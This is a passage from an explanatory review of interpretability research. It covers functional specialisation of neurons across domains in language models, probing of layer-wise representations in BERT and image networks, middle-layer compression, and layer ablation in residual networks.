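To check this, the researchers measured how similar the prompts of different tasks were, using four standard methods. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups, once by neuron overlap and once by each similarity measure. They then compared the groups with the four domains. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best similarity measure, which uses a network trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, scored 0.39. The model's initial representations of the words scored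 0.04.

They also tested whether two tasks from the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. Such tasks do, by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with the three simpler measures of similarity and by 0.14 with the sentence network. This is good evidence that wording doesn't explain all of the overlap, though it may explain a good deal.

The controls also cover only the prompts. Attribution patching selects neurons that favour one answer over another just before the model gives it, so neurons that help produce numbers could appear on the lists for many arithmetic tasks, whatever the calculation. Comparing tasks with similar answers but different reasoning would help to distinguish these neurons from those involved in the reasoning. Some code tasks have words as answers and others have numbers, so the existing data might allow a partial test.

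Another limitation is that the four domains come from neuroscience. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested directly against brain activity, and that they assigned these to domains according to what each brain network is thought to do. The match of 0.78 shows that the four domains describe these 46 tasks well, but not that language models have four main divisions, because the researchers told the algorithm to produce four groups and had built or selected the tasks to represent those domains.

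The study locates neurons rather than weights. Different neurons have different incoming weights, so the low overlap across domains implies that some of the weights are separate too. The researchers found functional specialisation, but they did not measure whether the neurons of one domain connect strongly to each other, so the study does not show whether the specialised neurons also form clusters.

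### What GPT-2 can show

Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The model chose the correct answer in both versions for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. The last three scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually chose the same answer in both versions, and that answer is correct in only one of them.

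Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across domains, but most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. The researchers conclude that the separation depends on the model's ability to do the tasks and isn't produced by the datasets or the method. They call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, which overstates the difference. The effect was 0.37 standard deviations in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models.

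The comparison with GPT-2 is a useful check on the method, since the same tasks and calculations gave a much weaker pattern. But it can't show what causes the separation, because GPT-2 differs from the other models in size, training and ability. It is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller, was trained on different data, and had no later training to follow instructions. The researchers also had to include problems that GPT-2 gets wrong, whereas they tested the large models only on problems those models get right. Finding out how much overlap the large models had before training would require a comparison with untrained copies.

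The six large models come from four families, so the pattern they share isn't peculiar to one developer. But all six are transformers trained on large collections of text, and either the architecture or the text could be responsible. The study makes an explanation based on energy less likely. Brains save energy by keeping most neurons inactive, which may encourage specialisation, but the training loss of these models doesn't penalise active neurons. Han and colleagues instead suggest that using separate neurons keeps different computations from interfering with each other.

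### Language units and the mixed results for reasoning

An earlier study, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), borrowed its method more directly from neuroscience. To find the language regions of a person's brain, researchers compare its activity during sentences with its activity during lists of meaningless words. AlKhamissi and colleagues made the same comparison in language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They recorded the values that each layer passes to the next, which they call units, and selected the units whose activation increased most reliably for sentences.

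Disabling a selected 0.125% of the units clearly reduced performance on three language benchmarks, averaged across ten models, while disabling the same number of random units had little effect. With 1% of the units disabled in this way, the models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox", and one produced fragments such as "foxfool". With random units disabled instead, four of the five models shown still finished the sentence correctly, and the fifth wrote "lazy lamb" instead of "lazy dog". The selected units also responded more strongly to ordinary language than to equations or computer code.

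The method worked less well for other abilities. The researchers used similar contrasts to look for units specialised in demanding reasoning and in understanding other people's thoughts. Disabling these units did significantly more damage than disabling random ones in only three of the ten models for reasoning and four for social tasks. Han and colleagues found separation between domains in all six of their models, although it was weakest for the social domain.

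Several differences between the studies could explain this. The largest model in which AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled units had 13 billion parameters, and some of their models may have been too weak at reasoning to contain many units specialised for it. Each of their units also sums contributions from all earlier layers, so it is less likely than a feed-forward neuron to have a single function. Finally, they selected units by comparing responses to two kinds of text, which finds units that respond to the difference whether or not the model uses them, while attribution patching takes the effect on the answer into account when selecting units.

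The language result also has a weakness. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even storing these values imprecisely can ruin a model. If the contrast selected such neurons, setting them to zero would damage all of the model's abilities, not just language. The statistical test offers some protection, because it compares the difference between sentences and non-words with how much a unit normally varies, so large values alone would not get a unit selected. But a model that writes "foxfool" would probably fail at reasoning too. To establish that these units form a language module, researchers would have to show that the model can still reason without them, as Han and colleagues did for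 their own neurons.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues looked for whole mechanisms instead of the most important neurons. They compared five formal tasks, which concern grammar and word meanings, with five functional ones, such as recalling capitals and keeping track of objects. In this study, "formal" refers to the form of language, so it corresponds to Han's language domain and not to formal reasoning. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward parts that can do the task when all other connections carry activations from a changed version of the problem. They measured how well a circuit works by its faithfulness:

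F = (m_C − m₀)/(m − m₀)

Here m is the full model's preference for the correct answer, m_C is the preference when only the circuit carries the right information, and m₀ is the preference when nothing does. If these values are 4, 2.8 and −4, then F = 6.8/8 = 0.85, the minimum the researchers required. They estimated each connection's importance with a refinement of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two versions, because the simple estimate is often inaccurate. They also kept connections with large negative effects, which Han and colleagues left out.

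They tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and compared the circuits in two ways. One was the share of connections in either circuit that belonged to both. The other was cross-task faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit for one task performs another. The medians were:

| | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared connections | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
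| Cross-task faithfulness | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The first measure shows hardly any sign of a common language module. The second shows a clearer separation between formal and functional tasks, and the separation grew when the researchers repeated the analysis with individual neurons. The two measures can differ because circuits that share few connections may still share the most important ones. Even so, a typical formal circuit recovers little of the model's performance on another formal task (median 0.11).

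Han and colleagues found a sharper separation than the circuit study, with ten times as much overlap among language tasks as between language and other domains. The two studies report fairly similar overlap among language tasks (9.9% in Han and colleagues, 15% in the circuit study) but very different overlap between language and other domains (1.0% and 11%). The length of the lists could account for much of this disagreement. A circuit has to include everything a task needs, while a list of the top 0.1% of neurons leaves out most of the supporting components. When Han and colleagues extended their lists to 5% of neurons, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across domains fell to 1.4, the same as in the circuit study (0.15 to 0.11). The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the studies used different models, tasks and units.

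Every circuit included the feed-forward parts of all layers. Hanna and colleagues call this shared core an "MLP backbone" (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, another name for a feed-forward part). Removing the shared connections cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap between tasks only from 0.11 to 0.10. The use of English in both functional and formal tasks does not fully explain their overlap, because symbolic arithmetic and a task that involved repeating random tokens also shared some connections with the formal tasks, 9% on average.

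"Language" may be too broad a category. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna and colleagues studied tasks as different as matching a verb to its subject and knowing that a rose is a flower. Three of their grammatical tasks grouped together by shared connections, while the task about roses grouped with functional ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports shared units within a narrower group of tasks.

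### Modules without preset domains

Researchers can also derive the groups from the activations. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, studied three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to texts from a large collection of instructions. Their algorithm sorts the neurons and texts jointly into matching groups. It moves one neuron or text at a time to the group that most improves a score. The score is high when neurons respond strongly to the texts in their own group and when no group is very small.

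The groups had recognisable themes, such as programming, mathematics and writing. When the researchers asked for 20 groups instead of 10, programming split into narrower groups, including one for debugging, and writing split into creative, formal and professional styles. A simple classifier could predict a text's category from the average activity of each group. With 15 groups in the largest model, the classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% when k-means formed the groups. The groups therefore carry information about the texts, but most of it doesn't depend on the new algorithm.

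These results are weaker evidence for modules than the word "decoupled" suggests. The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group, even a neuron that responds equally to mathematics and programming, so the groups would be separate even if most neurons served several functions. The researchers also chose the number of groups. The main experiments involve no ablation, so they can't rule out that a neuron that responds to mathematical text detects the topic without helping to solve the problem. In Lange and colleagues' terms, the groups reflect upstream similarity, meaning similarity in what drives the neurons, while Han and colleagues also measured what the neurons affect.

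The two studies also differ on depth. Yu and colleagues found that information retrieval relied on earlier layers and that mathematics and code relied on later ones, whereas the domains that Han and colleagues tested mostly relied on the same layers. Retrieval was not one of those domains, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. For mathematics and code, both studies point to later layers.

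### Neurons that every task needs

Neurons that seem to matter for everything are the strongest challenge to a purely modular picture. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and other languages. They selected the neurons that were among the most active for all four prompts, which they call keystone neurons, and set their outputs to zero. They define a neuron more broadly than Han and colleagues do, counting the rows or columns of all the weight matrices, including those used for attention.

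| Model | Keystone neurons | General knowledge test: intact | Keystone neurons off | Random neurons off | Perplexity on web text: intact → keystone neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 71.3% | 0% | 70.6% | 11.8 → 522 |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 82.1% | 0% | 82.4% | 15.7 → 19.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 96 | 38.7% | 0% | 37.3% | 297 → 50,938 |

The 90 neurons in the Llama model are 0.007% of the total. Without them, the model also scored zero on mathematics, programming and multilingual problems. The neurons identified were largely the same for different prompts. Replacing their activations with typical non-zero values was as destructive as setting them to zero, so the model depends on how these activations change from token to token.

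A score of zero on the general knowledge test suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers, not necessarily that it had lost all its knowledge. The test is multiple-choice, so a model that had forgotten the facts would still get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. Qwen3-8B also scored zero on all four tests, but its perplexity rose only slightly, so at least that model kept much of its ability to predict text. Disabling random neurons was not always harmless. With 126 of them disabled, the same model's mathematics score fell from 94% to 64%.

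Keystone neurons are compatible with the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found, because the two methods detect different things. A keystone neuron is highly active whatever the task. If it is equally active in both versions of a problem, attribution patching gives it a score of zero, as with neuron C in the invented example. Minimal pairs cancel out what the two versions share, just as comparing sentences with non-words cancels out activity in the parts of the brain that process any visible text. The separation between domains therefore applies to the neurons that distinguish one answer from another, and these neurons rely on components that all the domains share.

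Keystone neurons also strengthen the criticism of the language units. In the Llama model, their activation is high on average and varies little relative to that average. When a neuron's activation varies little, even a small difference between sentences and non-words can count as highly reliable, so the test that AlKhamissi and colleagues used could select keystone neurons as language units. Disabling only the language units that are not keystone neurons would show how much of the damage is specific to language.

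## What layers at different depths represent

Han and colleagues found the neurons for language, reasoning and social understanding mostly in the same layers, so depth did little to separate these domains. The claim about depth is that representations become more abstract from layer to layer, whatever the subject. The first evidence came from image networks, where researchers can look at the patterns that excite a neuron. For language models, they have relied more on probes.

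### From edges to objects in image networks

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on 1.3 million photographs. To see what activated a neuron, they kept its activation, set all the others in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, back to the pixels. This produced a picture of the pattern in one photograph that had activated the neuron. They repeated this for the nine strongest activations of each neuron in a random sample of neurons.

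| Layer | Typical patterns |
|---|---|
| 2 | Corners and combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | Textures, such as mesh, and printed text |
| 4 | Parts typical of certain classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in different poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

Slightly shifting or rotating a photograph changed the first layer's activations greatly and the top layer's much less, as expected if later layers represent objects rather than pixels. The lower layers also settled earlier in training, within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50.

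The pictures were convincing but hard to check. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of another network. The method works less well without max pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest activation in each small area, because the reverse pass uses the positions of these activations. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, names subjectivity as a major limitation of visualisation, since the researchers who propose a method usually interpret the pictures themselves. Nine strong responses are also a poor guide to a neuron's weaker ones, which could reveal other functions.

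Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection by eye with a count. They used images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, and called a neuron highly active wherever its activation was in its own top 0.5%. For each neuron and concept, they calculated

IoU = (area where the neuron is highly active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these is true)

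A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two equally large areas need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. But the labels suited late layers better than early ones, because they covered 584 kinds of object but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and had no category for edges. When Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the automatic labels of interpretable neurons, the judges accepted 71% in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 82% of the descriptions that other people had written for the first layer,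 so those neurons did detect something recognisable, but the set of labels often had no word for it. The counts are therefore better evidence of where object detectors appear than of what earlier layers detect.

The same study shows that this hierarchy exists in individual neurons, not just in the information a layer carries. Randomly rotating the activations of the fifth layer turned each neuron into a mixture of all 256. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the next layer could undo the rotation and leave the network's classifications unchanged. AlexNet also developed more detectors for high-level concepts when it learned to recognise scenes than when it learned to recognise objects.

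### From grammar to meaning in BERT

Traditional language software worked in stages: it identified word classes, then grammatical structure, then aspects of meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order. For each task, they trained a series of probes. The first had access only to the initial representations of the words (layer 0), the next also to layer 1, and so on. They recorded how much each additional layer improved the score and summarised the gains as

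expected layer = (1 × Δ₁ + 2 × Δ₂ + … + L × Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)

where Δ₁ is the gain from adding layer 1 and L is the number of layers. If the score rises from 70 to 80, 84 and 86 over three layers, the gains are 10, 4 and 2, and the expected layer is (10 + 8 + 6)/16 = 1.5.

Across BERT's layers, information about parts of speech appeared first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was about the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while some kinds of semantic information were spread over nearly all of them.

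The order of the stages was more stable than the layers at which they appeared. In the 24-layer model, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, but a probe with access to all the layers at once relied mostly on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can label correctly from shallow cues. In ELMo, an older model with two recurrent layers, they found that the first recurrent layer was the most informative for every task. The sequence of stages therefore does not appear in every language model, though a model with only two such layers could hardly show one.

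Individual sentences can depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", a probe on the 12-layer model first labelled "toronto" as a place. Tenney and colleagues report that its semantic role, as the one being "smoked", was clear by layers 2–3, but the entity label changed from place to organisation (the sports team) only over layers 3–7. The role therefore became clear before the entity type was settled, the reverse of the traditional order. In another sentence, "china today" changed from an ordinary noun and a date to the name of a television network. The part of speech changed in layers 3–5, the entity type changed in layers 4–5, and the role became clear in layers 6–9, so the corrections roughly followed the usual order. Tenney and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous sentences, and the examples do not show how common such departures are. For 89% of words, the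 probe had the right part of speech at layer 0, before any context was available.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, accepted these measurements but questioned what they mean. Tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are. The two words in "New York" are adjacent, while a verb can be many words away from its subject. The researchers therefore sorted the test examples by this distance. At every distance, BERT resolved grammatical links in earlier layers than names. But if a test set contained only long grammatical links and short names, the average would put the links later. When the researchers gave both tasks in a pair the same mix of distances, the order reversed for some pairs.

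Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by choosing the mix of short and long distances separately for each task. That is less than 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings, so the order is still constrained. But the variation means that part of the apparent progression from grammar to meaning is a progression from short to long distances.

The broad pattern extends beyond English. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one. But the most informative layers came earlier in the multilingual model, and a closer look at parts of speech showed that the stages were less clearly separated.

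### What probes leave open

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may learn a task that the network does not perform. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by giving probes a meaningless control task. They gave each distinct word a random label from the set used for real parts of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always have label 17. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

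| Layer of ELMo | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First | One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| First | One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Second | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

All four probes score almost equally well on the real task, but the large one could also memorise nearly all the random labels, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. For parts of speech, the first layer has slightly higher accuracy, but the second has clearly higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe look up their usual part of speech. Which layer represents a property "best" can therefore depend on how one allows for memorisation.

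Control tasks also have a weakness, because a high score can reflect the layer as well as the probe. The control assumes that the activations contain nothing useful for the meaningless task, but its labels depend on the identity of the word, which activations usually preserve. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although it appeared to add little knowledge of its own by another test.

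Researchers now also design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all 50 real probes in the main analysis scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

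Even a sound probe shows only that information is present. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses that information by removing it from the last layer. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

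| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction, intact | Random directions deleted | Property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

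Probes could easily read the boundaries of phrases, but deleting them did not lower accuracy when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. When the word was hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, deleting the boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% or 56.2%, far less than the loss of more than 23 points from deleting parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. If so, probes on the last layer were detecting information that the model no longer needed, and a high probe score at some depth does not show that the model uses the information there.

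Their method is less informative for properties with many types. For grammatical links, which have 41 types, they had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting random directions also reduced it, to 12.3%.

### Middle layers of current language models

Recent studies still find that what a layer represents depends on its depth. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compares encoder language models such as BERT, which read a whole passage at once, with decoder language models, which predict the next token from those before it. Readability tended to peak in earlier layers for features of individual words than for features of meaning, and models of both types shared this order. The exact layers depended on how the researchers extracted a word's representation from the model, and the last layer was rarely the best for reading these features.

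The evidence for specific layers is more scattered. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues on Llama-2, a 32-layer decoder, in which information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8. It adds that later layers are usually more informative in encoder models. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for an emotion and its components became much more accurate in the middle layers, then levelled off near 100%. Probes trained on some early layers were also highly accurate there but did poorly on later layers. The paper takes this as a sign that the early probes relied on superficial cues such as sentence length. That is plausible, but the probes would also fail if the model stored the same information in different directions at each depth.

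Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of layers in *Layer by Layer*. They used each layer's activations as a summary of a text and tested these summaries on 32 tasks of classifying, grouping or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one, by an average of between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle of the network. This held for decoders (Pythia and Llama 3), for BERT, and for Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent mechanism instead of attention.

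To explain the pattern, they measured how compressed the representation is at each layer. Their main measure, matrix-based entropy, works as follows for a single prompt:

1. Put the activations of the N tokens at one layer into a matrix Z, with one row per token.
2. Compute K = ZZᵀ. Each entry compares two tokens and is large when their activations point the same way.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of K and divide each by their sum, which gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1.
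4. Calculate the entropy of the shares.

The general formula has an adjustable order α:

S_α = 1/(1 − α) × ln(p₁^α + p₂^α + …)

As α approaches 1, the setting that Skean and colleagues typically use, this becomes

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a prompt has four tokens whose activations all have length 1. If the activations are all at right angles to each other, each share is 1/4 and S = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If they form two pairs, with identical activations within each pair and a right angle between the pairs, there are two shares of 1/2 and S = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If all four are identical, S = 0. In these three cases e^S is 4, 2 and 1, the number of directions the tokens effectively occupy.

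In Pythia, entropy was high near both ends of the network and had a pronounced minimum in the middle, roughly where the task scores peaked. This minimum became more pronounced during training and was more pronounced in larger models, across sizes from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The earliest layers changed little after the initial phase of training, much as the lower layers of Zeiler and Fergus's image network settled first. Repeating tokens in the prompt lowered entropy further in the middle layers, while random tokens raised it mainly in the first few layers.

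Low entropy doesn't necessarily mean abstraction, however. The published formula does not equalise the lengths of the activations, so one very long vector can dominate the result. If the four tokens at right angles had lengths 1, 1, 1 and 20, S would fall from 1.39 to about 0.05, although their directions would be as distinct as before. Compression also can't fully explain why middle layers do better on the tasks, because BERT's middle layers beat its last one even though its entropy stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues found a strong relationship between their measures and task scores in Pythia-410M, but that analysis compares the layers of a single model, where any two quantities that change with depth are likely to be correlated.

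*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that some studies examine what a probe can read, others how similar two layers are, and others the shape of the activations, but researchers have rarely applied these methods together to the same models and tasks. If one study finds a peak at layer 7 and another finds it at mid-depth, the difference may therefore come from the measures rather than the models.

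### Why the last layers turn back towards words

The training objective of a next-word predictor gives a good reason for the decline at the end. The model scores each word w in its vocabulary as u_w · h, where h is the final activation (after rescaling) and u_w is a list of learned weights for that word. The loss depends on h only through these scores, so the last layer has to organise activations by which word comes next, which can differ from what the text means.

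The final layers of a language model have to make the activations for some texts with different meanings more alike, and the activations for some texts with the same meaning less alike. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" mean different things, but both are likely to continue with "Paris", so their final activations should give that word a high score. An English sentence and its French translation mean the same thing but need different next words.

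The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites measurements that fit this account. In multilingual models, representations of different languages became more similar until about three-quarters of the way through the network, then diverged. The review concludes that the first and last layers deal with a specific language and the layers between them hold more conceptual representations.

One way to track how activations become word predictions is to pass each layer's activations through the model's own output stage and measure how well they predict the next token, as in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026). This measures how close the activations are to the format the output stage uses. A middle layer can score badly even if it represents the text well, because later layers have not yet converted that representation into scores for words.

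Results from image models support the idea that the training objective matters. Skean and colleagues tested five vision transformers. In four of them, ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, accuracy rose steadily up to the last layers. The fifth, AIM, was trained to predict the next patch of an image from the previous ones, and it had its lowest entropy and highest accuracy in the middle layers, like Pythia. The researchers conclude that this kind of prediction, and not the type of data, causes the bottleneck in the middle. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on only one image model trained this way, and the five models differ in more than their objective. Mamba also predicts the next token, yet it compressed its middle layers less than Pythia did, so architecture probably matters too.

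### How much of the order the architecture forces

In a convolutional network, some progression is unavoidable. A neuron in AlexNet's first layer receives input from a patch of 11 × 11 pixels, far too small to contain a whole dog in a typical photograph. Each later layer combines neighbouring patches, so a neuron in the fifth convolutional layer can receive input from 163 × 163 pixels. Later layers also receive the image only through the outputs of earlier layers. Object detectors could therefore hardly come first, whatever the network learned, but a neuron that receives input from a large area won't necessarily detect objects.

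Transformers have no such restriction on the field of view, because attention can connect any two words in BERT from the first layer. Yet Slobodkin and colleagues found that the expected layer for several tasks, including semantic roles and coreference, rose as they included examples with longer distances. Training therefore seems to produce BERT's progression from local to distant relations, although a relation that depends on other relations may still need several layers.

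To separate architecture from training, researchers can compare networks that have the same layers but learned different things. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, did this with five versions of an eight-layer network based on AlexNet, using the human brain as a yardstick. Visual processing in the brain begins with simple features and moves on to complex ones, so if a network has a similar hierarchy, its later layers should resemble later brain activity. The comparison worked like this:

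1. Show 118 photographs of objects to the network and to 15 people, while recording the people's brain activity every millisecond with magnetoencephalography (MEG).
2. For each of the 6,903 pairs of photographs, measure how different the two responses are, once for every layer and once for every moment in the brain.
3. Correlate each layer's list of differences with the brain's list at each moment, and note when the correlation peaks.
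4. Correlate the layer's number with the time of its peak. A positive result means that later layers match later brain activity.

| Network | Training | Correlation between layer and peak time | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 900,000 photographs in 683 object categories | 0.35 | 0.0007 |
| Scene | About as many photographs in 216 scene categories | 0.44 | 0.001 |
| Untrained | None (random weights) | −0.60 | 0.0003 |
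| Random labels | Object photographs with randomly assigned categories | −0.01 | 0.94 |
| Noise | Images of smoothed noise in 1,000 arbitrary categories | −0.04 | 0.68 |

All five networks resembled the brain to some extent, including the untrained one, so architecture alone produces some similarity. But from about 166 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, the untrained network resembled the brain significantly less than the object network did. Its order was also reversed, with later layers matching earlier brain activity. Only the object and scene networks, which had learned real categories, had the expected order, with later layers matching later activity. These two did not differ significantly in this respect, so the result does not require one particular set of categories.

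Brain scans that show where activity occurs gave similar results. The untrained network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than the object network did, but matched two higher areas worse. Cichy and colleagues note that networks with a stage of convolution, nonlinearity and normalisation can respond to edges even with random weights, which may explain the match with V1. In the inferior temporal cortex, a higher area involved in recognising objects, the untrained network again had a reversed order. The scene network had no significant order there (0.26, p = 0.155), so its agreement with the brain was clearer for the timing of activity than for its location.

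This is strong evidence against architecture as the whole explanation, since all five networks had the same architecture. The kind of training the hierarchy needs is less clear. Networks trained on random labels or noise performed at chance on real categories, but this does not show whether they had memorised their own training labels. That could matter, because Filan and colleagues found clusters in networks that had memorised random labels but not in networks that had failed to learn them. The five-network study also measures similarity to the brain, so a network could build up abstract features in a different order from the brain's and still score zero. The order was not uniform even in the object network, where the relationship was weakly negative over the first four layers and strongly positive over the last four.

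The closest parallel for language models comes from Heap and colleagues, who compared trained and random transformers and found that an indirect sign of abstraction grew with depth only in the trained ones.

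## Removing, swapping and resetting layers

Probes and comparisons with the brain record a network's activations without changing anything, so they can't show whether a layer has to be where it is. To test that, researchers remove, swap or reset layers. If a layer has a function that depends on its depth, removing it should cause a specific failure. Moving it should also cause one, because the network would not yet have computed the input the layer needs or would already have changed it. If performance hardly drops, either the layer does little or other layers can compensate.

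### Transferred and reset layers in image networks

Early experiments moved layers between networks. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how general or task-specific each layer of a convolutional network was. They copied the first n layers of a network trained on task A into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained the new network on task B, according to *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018).

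The first layer's edge and colour filters suited many datasets and tasks, while neurons in higher layers were more specialised for the original task. Transfer worked less well the more the two tasks differed, although features from even a distant task could be better than random ones. Specialisation only partly explained poor transfer. Splitting the network between layers also separated neurons that had adapted to each other, and this coordination was hard to restore with further training. A drop in performance at a certain depth can therefore reflect lost coordination as well as how task-specific that layer is.

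In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer saved a network's weights at the start of training and at later points. After training, they reset one layer to its saved weights, left the others alone and measured performance again. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) summarises the main result: in common image classifiers, the weights of the later layers tended to change a lot during training, yet the networks still performed well when these layers were reset to early values, sometimes even to the random starting values.

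In sufficiently wide dense networks trained on handwritten digits, any single layer above the first could be reset to its starting weights without ruining the network. Resetting all of these layers together did ruin it, but resetting every other layer, or about half of them, did not. A layer that can be reset alone may therefore still be useful, since the network may need some of these layers but no particular one. Resetting is also a mild change, because the other layers began training with those starting weights in place.

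### The residual stream

Later experiments have mostly used transformers, whose design makes it easier to remove a layer. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream:

h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the list of activations for one token as it enters layer l, a_l is the output of the layer's attention heads and m_l is the output of its feed-forward part. With two layers, f₁ and f₂, the final sum is

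h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀))

If researchers delete the first layer, h₀ + f₂(h₀) remains. The second layer still receives h₀, which was already part of its usual input. In a network without such a sum, the second layer would normally receive only the output of f₁, so deleting f₁ would give it an entirely unfamiliar input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites a comparison by Veit and colleagues, who found that image networks tolerated the deletion of layers only if they had residual connections.

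The damage from removing a layer also depends on how much the layer adds to the running sum. Suppose the sum has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to it. Removing that layer changes the sum's direction by only about 6 degrees. The next layer rescales its input, so its output depends mostly on that direction.

Even before training, late layers change the sum of the layers' contributions proportionally less than early layers do. If every contribution had length 1 and pointed in an unrelated direction, the sum of n contributions would have length √n. The next contribution would be 20% as long as the sum after 25 steps, but only 10% as long after 100. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay discourages this. Networks may therefore tolerate losing late layers partly because of the architecture and the compute regime, rather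 than because of anything they learned from their data.

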